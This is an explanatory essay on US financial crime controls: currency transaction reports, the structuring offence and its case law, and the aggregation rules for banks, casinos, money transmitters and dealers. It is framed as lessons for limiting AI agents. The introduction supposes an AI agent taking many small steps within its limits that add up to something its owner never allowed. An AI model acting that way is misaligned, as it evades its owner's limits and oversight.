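# Transaction structuring, aggregation rules and velocity limits in financial crime control, and what they offer for limiting AI agents

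## Cash reports and the $10,000 threshold, from 1970

Transaction structuring means splitting or arranging transactions to evade a reporting or record-keeping rule. It exists because many controls on money apply only at a threshold, an amount or count that triggers a duty to report, check or block. Someone who stays under the threshold every time can still move as much in total as someone who crosses it once. Governments and payment companies have responded with aggregation rules, which treat several transactions as one, and velocity limits, which cap the number or total value of payments within a period. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as payments, with little human direction) now face a similar problem because an agent can take many small steps, each within its limits, that add up to something its owner never allowed. The American cash report is one of the oldest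 of these financial controls.

If a customer deposits $24,000 in banknotes at a US bank all at once, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR). US financial institutions file these reports on cash totalling more than $10,000 in one business day.

Now suppose she makes three deposits of $8,000 on the same Tuesday, at three branches of that bank. Each deposit is below $10,000, but the bank must add them together if it knows that they were made by or for the same person, under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The total is $24,000, so the bank files a CTR.

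In a third version, she deposits $8,000 a day on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. No deposit triggers a CTR because each day's total is below $10,000.

Her account holds $24,000 by Thursday evening in all three versions, but her reason for the deposits determines whether the third is legal. Depositing $8,000 a day is legal if that is what her restaurant takes in, but it is a federal crime if she split up the money to keep the bank from reporting it. The teller may see no difference between the two cases.

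FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet that explains why banks ask customers for identification, includes a very similar case. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that writes and administers the reporting rules.) Bob has $24,000 from illegal activities and uses it to buy wire transfers of $6,000 each, sometimes skipping a day between them. In another example, Jane needs $18,000 in cash to pay for wood-carving supplies, so she cashes a $9,000 personal check on Monday and another on Tuesday. Nothing suggests that her money comes from crime, but she is still structuring because she split the sum to avoid the report.

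### Why the bank counter

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime appear legal. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* divides it into three steps. In placement, the launderer secretly puts the money into the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it around to create confusion, for instance by wiring it through many accounts. In integration, the launderer uses further transactions to give the money a plausible origin. Buying and reselling property is a common example.

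Bank supervisors regard placement as the point where a launderer is most exposed. FFIEC's *Introduction* to the manual that US bank examiners use calls it the "first and most vulnerable stage" (FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking agencies set common examination standards). A drug seller's takings are in cash, which has no name attached and is hard to use for large purchases such as a house. At some point a person has to hand the cash over in front of someone who can record a name. Afterwards the money is harder to pick out, because it is one ledger entry among millions.

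Cash reports still have limits. FFIEC lists two ways of placing criminal cash: splitting it into deposits small enough to escape reporting, and mixing it with a legitimate business's takings. The second can work even when the bank files CTRs. If a launderer owns a busy car wash, each CTR records a car wash depositing cash, which looks ordinary.

### What the Bank Secrecy Act required

In 1970 Congress passed the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act, commonly called the Bank Secrecy Act, although it reduced bank secrecy. Congress acted after long hearings on how hard it was to obtain the bank records of people suspected of crimes, according to a summary of *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the Act. The legal publisher Justia reproduces the summary, which describes the Act's aim as financial information with "a high degree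 of usefulness" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations. The Act required banks to record their customers' identities, make microfilm copies of checks, and report large cash transactions to the Treasury.

The Act let the Secretary of the Treasury decide how large a cash transaction must be to require a report. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) quotes the relevant section at length. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation that it finalised in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. FinCEN's own history lists the $10,000 report among the provisions of the 1970 Act, and the press often calls it the 1970 threshold. The difference matters in practice because the Treasury can change the amount by issuing a new regulation.

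The $10,000 threshold has not risen, even for inflation. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of Congress from both parties were pressing FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it in July 2026. In September the Treasury was still only considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

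The bank has the duty to report. In *Ratzlaf*, the Court noted that the Secretary could have required a report from any participant in the transaction, including the customer, but chose to require one only from the institution. The woman with $24,000 therefore does not have to file a report. She also breaks no law by having the money. FinCEN tells customers that there is no general prohibition on handling large amounts of cash, and the bank files a CTR whatever the reason for the transaction, so filing one is not an accusation.

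The bank must file the report, but the customer decides how much cash to bring and when. A customer can therefore arrange transactions so that the duty to report never arises, even if the bank follows the rule fully.

For each report, the bank must verify and record the name and address of the person at the counter. If that person is acting for someone else, the bank also records the other party's identity, account number and Social Security or taxpayer number. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the part of the manual on cash reporting, requires the teller to check a document such as a driver's license and put its number on the report. A note reading "known customer" is not enough. People without an account at the bank must identify themselves in the same way. Some business customers that meet set criteria are exempt from reporting.

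The bank then has 15 calendar days to file the CTR electronically with FinCEN, and it keeps a copy for five years. The procedure doesn't delay the money. The customer can deposit $24,000 on Tuesday and wire it abroad on Wednesday, and the bank can still report the deposit on time more than a week later. The CTR goes into a database that police forces, prosecutors, tax investigators and financial regulators can search under agreements with FinCEN. They use it afterwards to trace the cash of someone they have already identified, or to find new cases from patterns in the filings. GAO counted roughly 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or about 46,000 a day.

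FinCEN did not exist when the Treasury designed the CTR. It dates its creation to 1990, when investigators lacked people to analyse financial intelligence, and its power to write rules to 1994. Between those dates Congress required a second report, the suspicious activity report (SAR), which an institution files confidentially when it suspects a crime. The common form for all US banks dates from April 1996. A bank can decide whether to file a CTR by adding up cash amounts, but filing a SAR takes judgment. In the third version of the $24,000 deposit, only a SAR can put the customer on record, and only if the bank's staff or software detect the three similar deposits and the bank doubts the innocent explanation. If the bank suspects structuring, it must file a SAR.

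### Five parts of a cumulative control

The cash report is a cumulative control, meaning it responds to a total instead of to each act alone. Any such control has five parts that its designer must decide on, whether it governs cash, card payments or an AI agent's purchases.

1. What counts. For a CTR it is currency, meaning coins and paper money, including foreign money. A check for $24,000 does not count. A wire transfer that the customer pays for in cash does, and so do cash loan payments and cash withdrawals from a machine.
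2. Whose acts count together. The bank adds up cash that it knows to be by or on behalf of one person, across all its domestic branches. Cash that the same person takes to a different bank is outside the sum.
3. Over what window. The aggregation window, the period over which transactions add up, is one business day. Weekend deposits count as the next business day's.
4. At what threshold. The total must be more than $10,000, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 triggers nothing.
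5. What follows. Here it is a report. Other controls lead to a check, in which someone looks before the transaction goes ahead, or to a block.

The second part is harder to settle than it looks. In another of FinCEN's examples, a married couple sell a vehicle for $15,000 in cash. The husband deposits $8,000 into their joint account in the morning. Later that day the wife deposits $1,500 into the joint account and $5,500 into her sister's account, and the $5,500 later returns to the couple. The totals are $9,500 and $5,500 by account, or $8,000 and $7,000 by depositor, so none reaches the threshold. The bank has to add the deposits together, for a total of $15,000, only if it knows that all of the cash belongs to the couple.

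The parts also depend on one another. Extending the window from one day to three while keeping the threshold at $10,000 would catch the three deposits of $8,000. It would also catch a shop that banks $4,000 every evening, because three evenings' deposits total $12,000. Raising the threshold to spare the shop would let larger single deposits go unreported. No combination of window and threshold separates the restaurant owner from the structurer when both deposit $8,000 a day, because the amounts and dates are identical. Telling them apart requires information about the customer or the purpose of the deposits.

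How much error is acceptable in a control depends largely on what the control does when triggered. An innocent customer who triggers a CTR loses some privacy and spends a few minutes showing a driver's license, so the Treasury could require the reports for everyone above a fairly low threshold. A block at the same threshold would stop an ordinary person from depositing the cash from selling a used truck. But a block can prevent a loss, which a report that arrives two weeks later cannot do.

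### Why a threshold on single acts invites splitting

People split payments to stay under thresholds long before there were laws against money laundering. In *Ratzlaf*, the Court recalled the Stamp Act of 1862, which put a two-cent duty on bank checks for $20 or more. More than a century before *Ratzlaf*, the Court had given the example of a careful person who owes $20 and lawfully avoids the duty by writing two $10 checks.

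The arithmetic is the same for banknotes as for checks. A rule on single acts depends on the largest one, so it applies here if any deposit exceeds $10,000. A cumulative rule depends on the sum. When the customer divides $24,000 into three equal deposits, the largest deposit falls from $24,000 to $8,000, but the sum doesn't change. Money is unusually easy to split because three deposits of $8,000 buy exactly what one deposit of $24,000 buys. Splitting is less of a worry where the parts are worth less than the whole, or where each extra act takes real effort, unlike the second signature needed to avoid the duty on checks.

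Once a bank totals each day's deposits, a customer gains nothing by splitting a deposit within the day, but can still stay under the threshold by spreading it across several days, people or banks, or by using a form of payment that does not count. Because the total resets each day, it limits the rate of unreported deposits, not their overall amount. Deposits of $8,000 on each of five working days come to $40,000 in a week without triggering a CTR.

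The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 but did not require a day's cash transactions to be added together until 1987, a year after Congress made structuring a crime.

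## How splitting transactions became a crime, 1985 to 1994

Before 1986 the Bank Secrecy Act had no provision against splitting cash transactions, so prosecutors relied on two general criminal laws. One makes it a crime to conceal a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device", and the other makes it a crime to cause someone else to do something that is a federal offence. If a customer bought several small cashier's checks (checks that a bank draws on itself) instead of one large one, prosecutors could argue that the customer had hidden the real transaction from the Treasury, or had caused the bank to break its duty to report.

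Defendants had a good defense because the duty to report belonged to the bank and arose only when a transaction exceeded $10,000. If every check was for $8,500, the bank may not have had to file a report, and the customer certainly never had to.

### The appeals courts disagree

Each regional federal appeals court covers an area called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the trial courts there. One of the government's defeats was *United States v. Anzalone*, 766 F.2d 676 (1st Cir. 1985). On November 13, 1980, Anzalone bought three checks for $8,500 each at two branches of the Haymarket Cooperative Bank. Between November 18 and December 1 he bought nine more, for $75,000 in total. He used all twelve to pay one brokerage firm for bonds. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank.

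The First Circuit threw out his convictions because he had no fair warning that he was committing a crime. The Treasury had chosen to require reports only from institutions, so a customer who read the regulation would reasonably conclude that it imposed no duty on him. The judges also cited a 1981 report to Congress by the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. According to the report, the regulations did not specifically prohibit splitting a large transaction to avoid the reporting rule, and the Treasury had known of flaws in them since 1975. If the government wanted customers to report structured transactions, the court wrote, it should require this "in plain language".

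A concurring judge treated the two sets of purchases differently. On November 13, Anzalone's purchases at one bank totaled more than $10,000, so in this judge's view the bank had a duty to report them, and Anzalone might have divided them among tellers in the hope that nobody would notice. The later checks created no such duty, and the judge found it strange to jail someone for buying one check on Monday and another on Tuesday instead of both on Monday. Critics of the structuring offence still rely on this distinction between concealing something from a bank that has a duty to report and keeping that duty from arising.

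Other judges had no such difficulty. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of Tobon-Builes, who had turned about $185,200 in cash into some 21 cashier's checks, partly under false names. The court found it enough that he knew of the reporting rule and set out to keep the banks from filing reports. Yet in 1986 the same court ruled for Denemark, who, according to the indictment reproduced on Justia, had obtained about 14 cashier's checks from about 14 institutions, again with some false names. The court may have ruled differently because, with purchases spread so widely, no single bank had to file a report.

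The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which the Solicitor General submitted to the Supreme Court in April 1988, listed the appeals courts that disagreed on whether a customer could be guilty of causing a bank not to report. The Second, Fourth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had accepted this theory and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth had rejected it, so the same purchases could lead to a prison sentence in Miami but not in Boston.

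### What Congress prohibited in 1986

Congress settled the matter with a new section of the US Code, 31 U.S.C. 5324. Counsel Stack's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a legal database entry, dates it to October 27, 1986, and quotes a clause that delayed its effect for three months. It was part of the Money Laundering Control Act, which also made money laundering itself a crime. The section originally prohibited three things, each only if a person did it "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements":

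- causing a financial institution not to file a required report, or trying to;
- causing it to file a report with a material omission or misstatement, or trying to;
- structuring a transaction with one or more institutions, helping someone else to do so, or attempting either.

Congress prohibited structuring in response to *Anzalone*. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the prohibition would apply "without regard to whether an individual transaction is, itself, reportable". The government no longer had to show that a bank had failed to meet a duty, so buying checks on different days at different banks could now lead to a conviction.

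The committee gave examples, which the Supreme Court later quoted in *Ratzlaf*. Someone with $18,000 in cash is liable if they buy two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank has to report. They are not liable if they split the purchase for any other reason. Someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not liable either, because $2,000 would not have required a report.

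### Purpose in place of a window

The Act did not define "structure", so banks asked the Treasury what it meant, and the Treasury issued a definition in January 1989. Under that definition, a person structures by making or attempting cash transactions, alone, with others or on someone else's behalf, in order to evade the reporting rules. The amounts and the number of institutions or days involved do not matter. *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), a bulletin from the Office of Regulatory Activities to savings institutions, reprints the rule with the Treasury's explanations. The rule's current text in the eCFR is nearly the same.

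This definition leaves open some of the five parts of a cumulative control. It covers only cash, as the CTR does, but it has no minimum amount and no aggregation window. Deposits at different banks count together, although no bank would add them up for a CTR. The definition also states that the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

A purpose requirement can replace all these limits because it provides another way to decide which transactions belong together. Deposits belong together for the CTR if they fall on the same business day, but for the offence they belong together if the customer divided the money to avoid a report, whether over three days or three years. The purpose requirement also distinguishes a restaurant owner from a structurer when both deposit $8,000 a day, which no time window could do.

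The drawback of this test is that a person has to weigh evidence to decide why a customer made the deposits, usually long afterwards. A bank's computer can total a day's deposits, but it can't make that judgment. Banks feared that the definition would require them to track cash over many days, but in 1989 the Treasury told them that they needed no new system. They should keep adding up one business day's cash and tell the authorities if they suspected structuring.

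The Treasury also described conduct typical of people trying to evade a report. A customer learns that the bank will file one and asks for some of the cash back. Another makes one deposit just before the bank's cutoff for the business day and a second just after it. A third deposits $8,000 a day for four days and on the fifth has the bank wire all $32,000 abroad. The wire suggests that the $32,000 was one sum all along, which the deposits alone could not show.

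Bank staff may explain the rule to a customer and say that structuring is illegal, but they may not advise the customer how to get around the rule, since that would be assisting structuring. A bank that suspects structuring and deliberately asks no questions can be liable as if it had known.

Courts have since restored a minimum total, but not a time limit. Roughly every ten days in 2007 and 2008, Robert Sperrazza, a Georgia doctor, cashed a bundle of patients' and insurers' checks at his bank, often for more than $9,000 but never for more than $10,000. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Ciraolo and colleagues, 2016) describes the Eleventh Circuit's ruling against him. Each count of structuring must include at least two transactions that together exceed $10,000, but the defendant need never have held that much at once. Someone who has $9,000 in checks, expects at least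 $1,000 more the next day, and cashes the $9,000 now to avoid a report is as guilty as someone who starts with $18,000 and splits it.

Prosecutors had charged Sperrazza with one count for each calendar year, which the government later conceded was a mistake because the two years were a single course of structuring. By the same logic, someone who breaks up $100,000 into many small deposits commits one crime, not one per deposit. The penalties do depend on a time window, since the maximum prison term doubles if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

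### Ratzlaf v. United States

The 1986 Act did not make clear how much a customer had to know to be guilty of structuring. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno, Nevada, $160,000 after an evening of blackjack. He had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and told the staff that he did not want a written report of the payment. A casino official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check without reporting anything. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him to nearby banks.

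The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He bought $9,500 cashier's checks, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one check each, but cancelled when staff said this would require a report. He paid off $76,000 with the checks, and a few weeks later gave three other people cash to buy more.

At Ratzlaf's trial, the judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew of the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sent him to prison. Before the Supreme Court, Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports, and the government did not claim that his cash came from crime. The dispute was over the meaning of "willfully". Section 5324 prohibited structuring, but the penalties were in section 5322,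 which applied to a person "willfully violating" the prohibition.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" in the penalty section had to require something more. Appeals courts had read the same penalty section, when they applied it to other reports, as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. The majority concluded that the defendant must know both that the bank has a duty to report and that structuring is unlawful.

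The government replied that nobody structures transactions innocently, so intending to evade the reports was wrongful enough by itself. Ginsburg disagreed and gave examples. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might make small deposits for fear that the bank's reports will make a burglary more likely, or to keep a former spouse from learning of the money. Many taxpayers lawfully stayed below the reporting threshold for gifts by giving $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day. According to the opinion, the Treasury had also considered requiring banks to tell customers about the structuring ban but dropped the idea in 1989.

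Justice Blackmun's dissent relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought the penalty section included "willfully" because it also covered other reporting duties, some of which did not specify a state of mind. A bank that deliberately fails to file a report it knows it must file also knows that it is breaking the law, but a customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing that he has one himself. Blackmun thought knowledge of the bank's duty was enough. Ten appeals courts had agreed with him and one had not. He also rejected the comparison with taxes, arguing that people are expected to arrange their affairs around tax thresholds, whereas evading a cash report deprives the government of everything the report was meant to provide.

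Blackmun made the stronger argument about what Congress intended. The only intent in the Senate committee's $18,000 example is to keep the bank from filing, and the majority acknowledged that some of the legislative history weighed against its reading. Ginsburg's examples are harder to answer, because they concern whether the conduct deserves punishment at all.

Blackmun also predicted that prosecution would become difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority thought juries could infer what defendants knew from what they did. Early results supported Blackmun's prediction. *Structuring*, an entry in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, reports that agents in investigations that had already closed had generally not gathered evidence that the suspects knew structuring was illegal. The government had to drop many pending cases. Courts then applied the ruling to old convictions,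 and large numbers of convicted defendants filed petitions.

### The 1994 amendment

Congress reversed the result in about eight months. A banking law that took effect on September 23, 1994, gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". For offences completed after that date, the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* requires proof only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirements. Offences completed earlier remained under the *Ratzlaf* standard. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argued that the standard may also apply to other financial crimes whose statutes still contain "willfully".

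Cronan (2018), then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, listed the current elements of the crime for Congress in *Testimony of John P. Cronan*: the person structured transactions, knew of the reporting requirements and intended to evade them. Knowledge of the reporting rule is still necessary because nobody can intend to evade a report without knowing that it exists. Someone who always deposits $9,000 and has never heard of a CTR therefore commits no crime, but someone who knows about CTRs and splits money to avoid one commits a crime even if they think splitting is legal.

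Congress has also extended the offence beyond the CTR. In 1992 it added a parallel ban for the reports that people must make when they carry large sums across the border. Since 2001 the offence has also covered certain record-keeping rules and geographic targeting orders, as FFIEC tells bank examiners. (These orders impose extra reporting in a named area.)

### Lawful money and private reasons

The offence applies regardless of where the money came from or why the customer wanted to avoid the report. Cronan told Congress that it covers people who deliberately get around the report to hide money from someone, to evade taxes, to keep the tax authorities from knowing their business, or for "some other reason". It therefore covers the shop owner in Ginsburg's example, who fears an audit, if she brings the bank $9,500 at a time to prevent a CTR.

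Two people could make identical deposits to protect lawful money from theft, and only one of them be guilty of structuring. The government's lawyers in Sperrazza's case discussed a trader who takes in $9,000 a day and banks it daily for fear of robbery. She is innocent because she wants to get the cash off her premises. Ginsburg's depositor also fears theft, but he is guilty because he keeps his deposits small to avoid a bank report, which he thinks might lead thieves to him.

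The best-known case of the offence is that of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. According to the facts he admitted in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, he agreed in 2010 to pay $3.5 million to a person identified as Individual A, to compensate for misconduct against that person decades earlier and to keep it confidential. From June 2010 to April 2012 he made fifteen cash withdrawals of $50,000. After bank staff questioned him about them in about April 2012, he began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time. He made at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totalling $952,000, from July 2012 to December 2014. He continued to pay Individual A in amounts of $50,000, and later $100,000.

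When FBI agents asked about the withdrawals, Hastert told them he was keeping the cash in a safe place. Prosecutors charged him with structuring and with lying to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to structuring, and prosecutors dropped the other charge in return. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months in prison, but the judge imposed fifteen months. Prosecutors had charged the crimes that "could still be prosecuted", according to the Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney's Office Following the Sentencing*.

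*Anti-structuring in the news!*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected to the charge against Hastert while the case was pending. It argued that while many laws require people to report events that have happened, this one requires them to create the event to be reported. When Hastert withdrew less than $10,000, no transaction above $10,000 had taken place, so the bank had nothing to report. The post also argued that prosecutors overreached by charging a prominent person with hindering an inquiry when they had charged no underlying crime.

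Sperrazza similarly argued in his own appeal that structuring requires a reportable transaction that would otherwise have taken place. Verrilli and colleagues agreed that, without the structuring, there must have been at least one reportable transaction. But they denied that it had to involve a single sum that the defendant already held, because a person can also split up a stream of income. One judge in Sperrazza's case would have limited the crime to sums above $10,000 that the defendant controlled. She still voted to uphold his convictions, since he had controlled that much on 28 separate days.

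The government's reply works well against Hastert because it is easy to tell what he would have done without the reporting rule. He had been withdrawing $50,000 at a time, stopped after the bank asked questions, and still needed the cash in lumps of $50,000. The objection is also overstated in one respect, because the law did not require him to make large withdrawals. He could have taken out $9,000 at a time for any reason except to prevent a report.

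The reply is weaker for the shop owner who fears an audit. Her takings arrive a little at a time, and one deposit a week is no more natural than two, so there may never have been a larger transaction for her to split. The charge then depends entirely on her purpose, which prosecutors need good evidence to prove. Ratzlaf had told the casino that he wanted no report, and Sperrazza had told a partner in his practice that he wanted to avoid "any reports". If a customer says nothing, the only evidence is the pattern of deposits, which may have an innocent explanation. The same problem later caused trouble when the government seized structured deposits without charging anyone.

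Australia also makes structuring a crime, and its reporting threshold is A$10,000 in cash. AUSTRAC is the country's financial intelligence agency. Its guidance *Reporting structuring*, which covers the rules in force until March 31, 2026, told institutions to report suspected structuring only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that avoiding a report was the customer's "sole or dominant purpose". The American statute has no such qualifier. In AUSTRAC's example, a customer named Cerise makes cash deposits of $4,000 and $7,000 on one day. The next day she deposits $9,000 and buys a bank cheque with another $6,500. Her bank checks her past transactions, finds that her income comes mainly from social security, and reports her.

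## How separate cash transactions are added together

31 CFR 1010.313 sets the rule for adding cash transactions together. The total depends on where and when the cash changed hands, in which direction, and how much the bank knows. Unlike the crime of structuring, the rule does not depend on why a customer split a deposit.

### What the bank adds up

The bank adds up cash from all its domestic branches, but not from branches abroad. Under the text in the eCFR, the institution also includes any facility, wherever located, that holds records of the domestic branches' transactions, so a bank would struggle to argue that records in a data center abroad fall outside its domestic business.

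The bank totals cash coming in and cash going out separately. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and withdraws $6,000 in the afternoon doesn't trigger a report, although the two transactions add up to $12,000. The bank also doesn't subtract one total from the other. A customer who deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000 an hour later has still brought in more than $10,000, so the bank files a CTR.

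Deposits made at night or on a holiday, like weekend deposits, count as the next business day's. This has an odd effect on a shop that puts $4,000 into the bank's night depository every evening. Its Monday deposit counts as Tuesday's cash, its Tuesday deposit as Wednesday's, and neither comes near the threshold. But the Friday, Saturday and Sunday deposits all count as Monday's, and together they come to $12,000. Unless the shop is exempt, the bank reports it every week because of the calendar. (The US Postal Service, which sells money orders, adds up cash by the ordinary day instead.)

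Finally, the bank must have "knowledge" that the transactions are by or on behalf of the same person. That person may be a company, and businesses with a common owner raise a separate problem. The rest of the rule is arithmetic, but what a bank knows depends on its staff and computers, so two banks can receive identical deposits and have different duties.

### What counts as knowledge

FinCEN's ruling *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992) treats a bank as knowing whatever any partner, director, officer or employee knows, and whatever any existing system, automated or manual, allows it to add up.

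In one of the ruling's examples, Andrew Weiner deposits $7,000 in cash at his savings bank, then returns to the same teller later that day and deposits $5,000 in a different account. The teller realises that the two deposits exceed $10,000, asks Weiner for his details and prepares a CTR. The bank connects the deposits only because the teller remembers the first one. A computer that totalled each account separately would have produced totals of $7,000 and $5,000, neither of which requires a report. If Weiner had gone to a different teller for the second deposit, the bank would have needed a system that adds up cash by customer to connect the two.

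In another example, no teller could have known the total. Mike Pelzer, an internal auditor, reads his bank's report of the previous day's cash and notices five deposits to a department store's account, made at three offices and totalling $25,000. Under the exemptions of the time, the bank did not have to report the store's deposits up to $17,000 a day, and each of the five was below that. Pelzer now knows that the total was above the limit, so the bank must file a CTR. Under FinCEN's definition, the bank seems to have had this knowledge already, through the system that produced the report, in which case it would have had to file even if Pelzer had not read the report.

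Pelzer's bank learned that it had to report only after the people with the cash had left. FinCEN encouraged banks in this position to search their records or telephone the store to find out who made the deposits. If they still could not find out, they ticked a box on the form to explain why the name was missing. In another example, two of the four deposits came through a night depository, where no employee saw the depositor. A report on a combined total may therefore lack the name of the person who handed over the cash, even though identifying that person was much of the reason for reporting cash at the counter. The report does show the number of transactions, the number of branches and their zip codes, so an investigator can see that several transactions made up the total.

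### Whether a weaker system pays

FinCEN's definition covers only systems that a bank already has. When the Treasury introduced the aggregation rule in 1987, a notice to brokerage firms (now on the website of FINRA, their self-regulatory body) said they did not have to adopt or buy new systems to detect several transactions on one day. An institution without such a system could rely on what its staff happened to notice.

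Suppose two banks each receive three cash deposits of $4,000 for one account, at three branches on the same day. One bank has software that totals each account's cash every evening, so it must file a CTR. The other bank has no duty to file, because its branches keep separate cash records that nobody compares. The better-equipped bank has more reports to prepare and more chances of being penalised for missing one.

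The Treasury tried to remove this difference. In September 1990 it proposed requiring banks with more than $100 million in deposits, and certain other financial institutions of any size, to maintain specific systems for adding up cash transactions. It abandoned the plan in 1994 in *Withdrawal of Proposed Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, so the duty to aggregate still depends on what the institution knows.

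Banks probably have little incentive to avoid knowing the cash total for each account. A bank needs an up-to-date balance for every account to operate, so it already holds most of the data. Once it has a system that can add up the cash, it can't claim not to know the total.

The incentive is stronger when the bank would have to connect several accounts, or recognise that different people are depositing cash for one customer. That takes matching software and staff the bank might not otherwise need, and every improvement in matching creates more reports to file, so the bank pays for both the software and the extra reporting. Its obligation to report suspicious activity creates an opposing incentive, because a bank that can't connect accounts will also miss suspicious patterns.

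### Casinos and their own records

Casinos have a separate rule, which FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation* reproduces. The threshold is the same, but casinos add up transactions over a gaming day, the 24-hour period that a casino open around the clock uses for its own accounts. A gambler's chip purchases at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. may therefore fall on the same gaming day, even though they fall on different calendar days.

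The rule is also more specific about knowledge. A casino has knowledge if an employee learns of the transactions on the job, including by examining the books, logs and computer records that the casino keeps by law or in the ordinary course of business. Suppose a gambler pays $6,000 in cash at a blackjack table and $5,000 at the cashier's window. A different employee takes each payment and logs the amount. Neither knows the total, and perhaps no machine adds it up, but the log entries add up to $11,000.

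Read literally, this rule still requires somebody to look at the logs. But it leaves a casino less room to avoid aggregation than FinCEN's definition leaves a bank, because it covers information already in the casino's records, even if nobody has added up the transactions. The bank definition refers instead to a system that can add them together. A casino could still benefit from keeping poorer records where the law doesn't specify what it must record.

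### Two agents and one licensee

FinCEN had to decide who knows what when a business takes in cash at many locations. Money transmitters often take in cash through agents, such as shops, which send it on under the transmitter's license. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) describes a customer who gives Agent A $7,000 in cash to wire to a named person, and on the same day gives Agent B another $7,000 for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the licensed transmitter knows about both.

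FinCEN reasoned as follows:

1. A financial institution includes all its agents as well as its branches, so the $14,000 went to one institution.
2. That institution has knowledge of both transactions, because the licensee does.
3. The cash came from one person on one business day and exceeded $10,000, so someone must file a CTR.
4. The licensee must file it, because the licensee is the one with knowledge of the total.

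The company that requested the ruling also asked about sending the money to two different recipients. The answer is the same, because the customer has still handed over $14,000. The recipients matter for the total of cash paid out, which is counted separately. If one person collects the whole $14,000 in cash from an agent, that agent must file its own CTR, so the same money can lead to a report at each end.

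This ruling places the duty on the licensee, which can add the payments together because every transfer passes through its records. Agents A and B each saw only one payment of $7,000, so neither could have complied. But the question put to FinCEN stated that the licensee knew of both payments, and the ruling does not say how hard a licensee must look for them. The ruling also would not help with a customer who used the agents of two competing transmitters, because neither company would have records of both payments.

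### Form 8300, for businesses outside finance

Car dealers, jewelers and other businesses outside finance report large cash payments on Form 8300. FinCEN's 2001 proposal, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, applied this duty to a business that receives more than $10,000 in coins or currency, either in one transaction or in total across two or more related ones.

Transactions between the same buyer and the same business are related if they take place within 24 hours. Transactions further apart are also related if the business knows or has reason to know that each is part of a connected series. When a customer pays for a single purchase in installments, the business adds up the payments for up to a year.

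Suppose a man buys a motorcycle for $6,000 in cash at 4 p.m. on Monday and another for $6,000 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The dealer must report $12,000 because the sales were less than 24 hours apart. If he had deposited the same sums at a bank at the same times, they would have fallen on two business days and the bank would have filed no report. The dealer's count covers any 24-hour period, so it doesn't reset at a fixed time as the bank's does. (Card companies use similar sliding windows to limit payments.) If he buys the second motorcycle on Thursday instead, the dealer must report the sales only if there is some reason to connect them, such as his having reserved both on Monday.

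A bank filing a CTR adds transactions together only if they fall on the same day and it knows that they belong to the same person. Under Form 8300, a car dealer adds payments together if they are close in time or if the dealer knows, or has "reason to know", that they are connected. The dealer's rule can therefore cover a slow series of payments that a bank's daily total would miss. Including "reason to know" also makes it harder for the dealer to use ignorance as an excuse.

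The dealer's rule is weaker for businesses with several branches. Each branch generally counts as a separate recipient unless it, or a central office, would ordinarily have reason to know who pays cash at the others. A chain whose shops share little customer information may therefore have to file fewer reports than one with a central customer database. The Treasury left banks with the same incentive not to share information.

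### Linked transactions in the European Union

The European Union will have a common rule that relies less on fixed periods. Regulation 2024/1624 is part of a set of laws against money laundering that takes effect on July 10, 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). The regulation sets a €10,000 threshold for two duties, and both count linked transactions as one.

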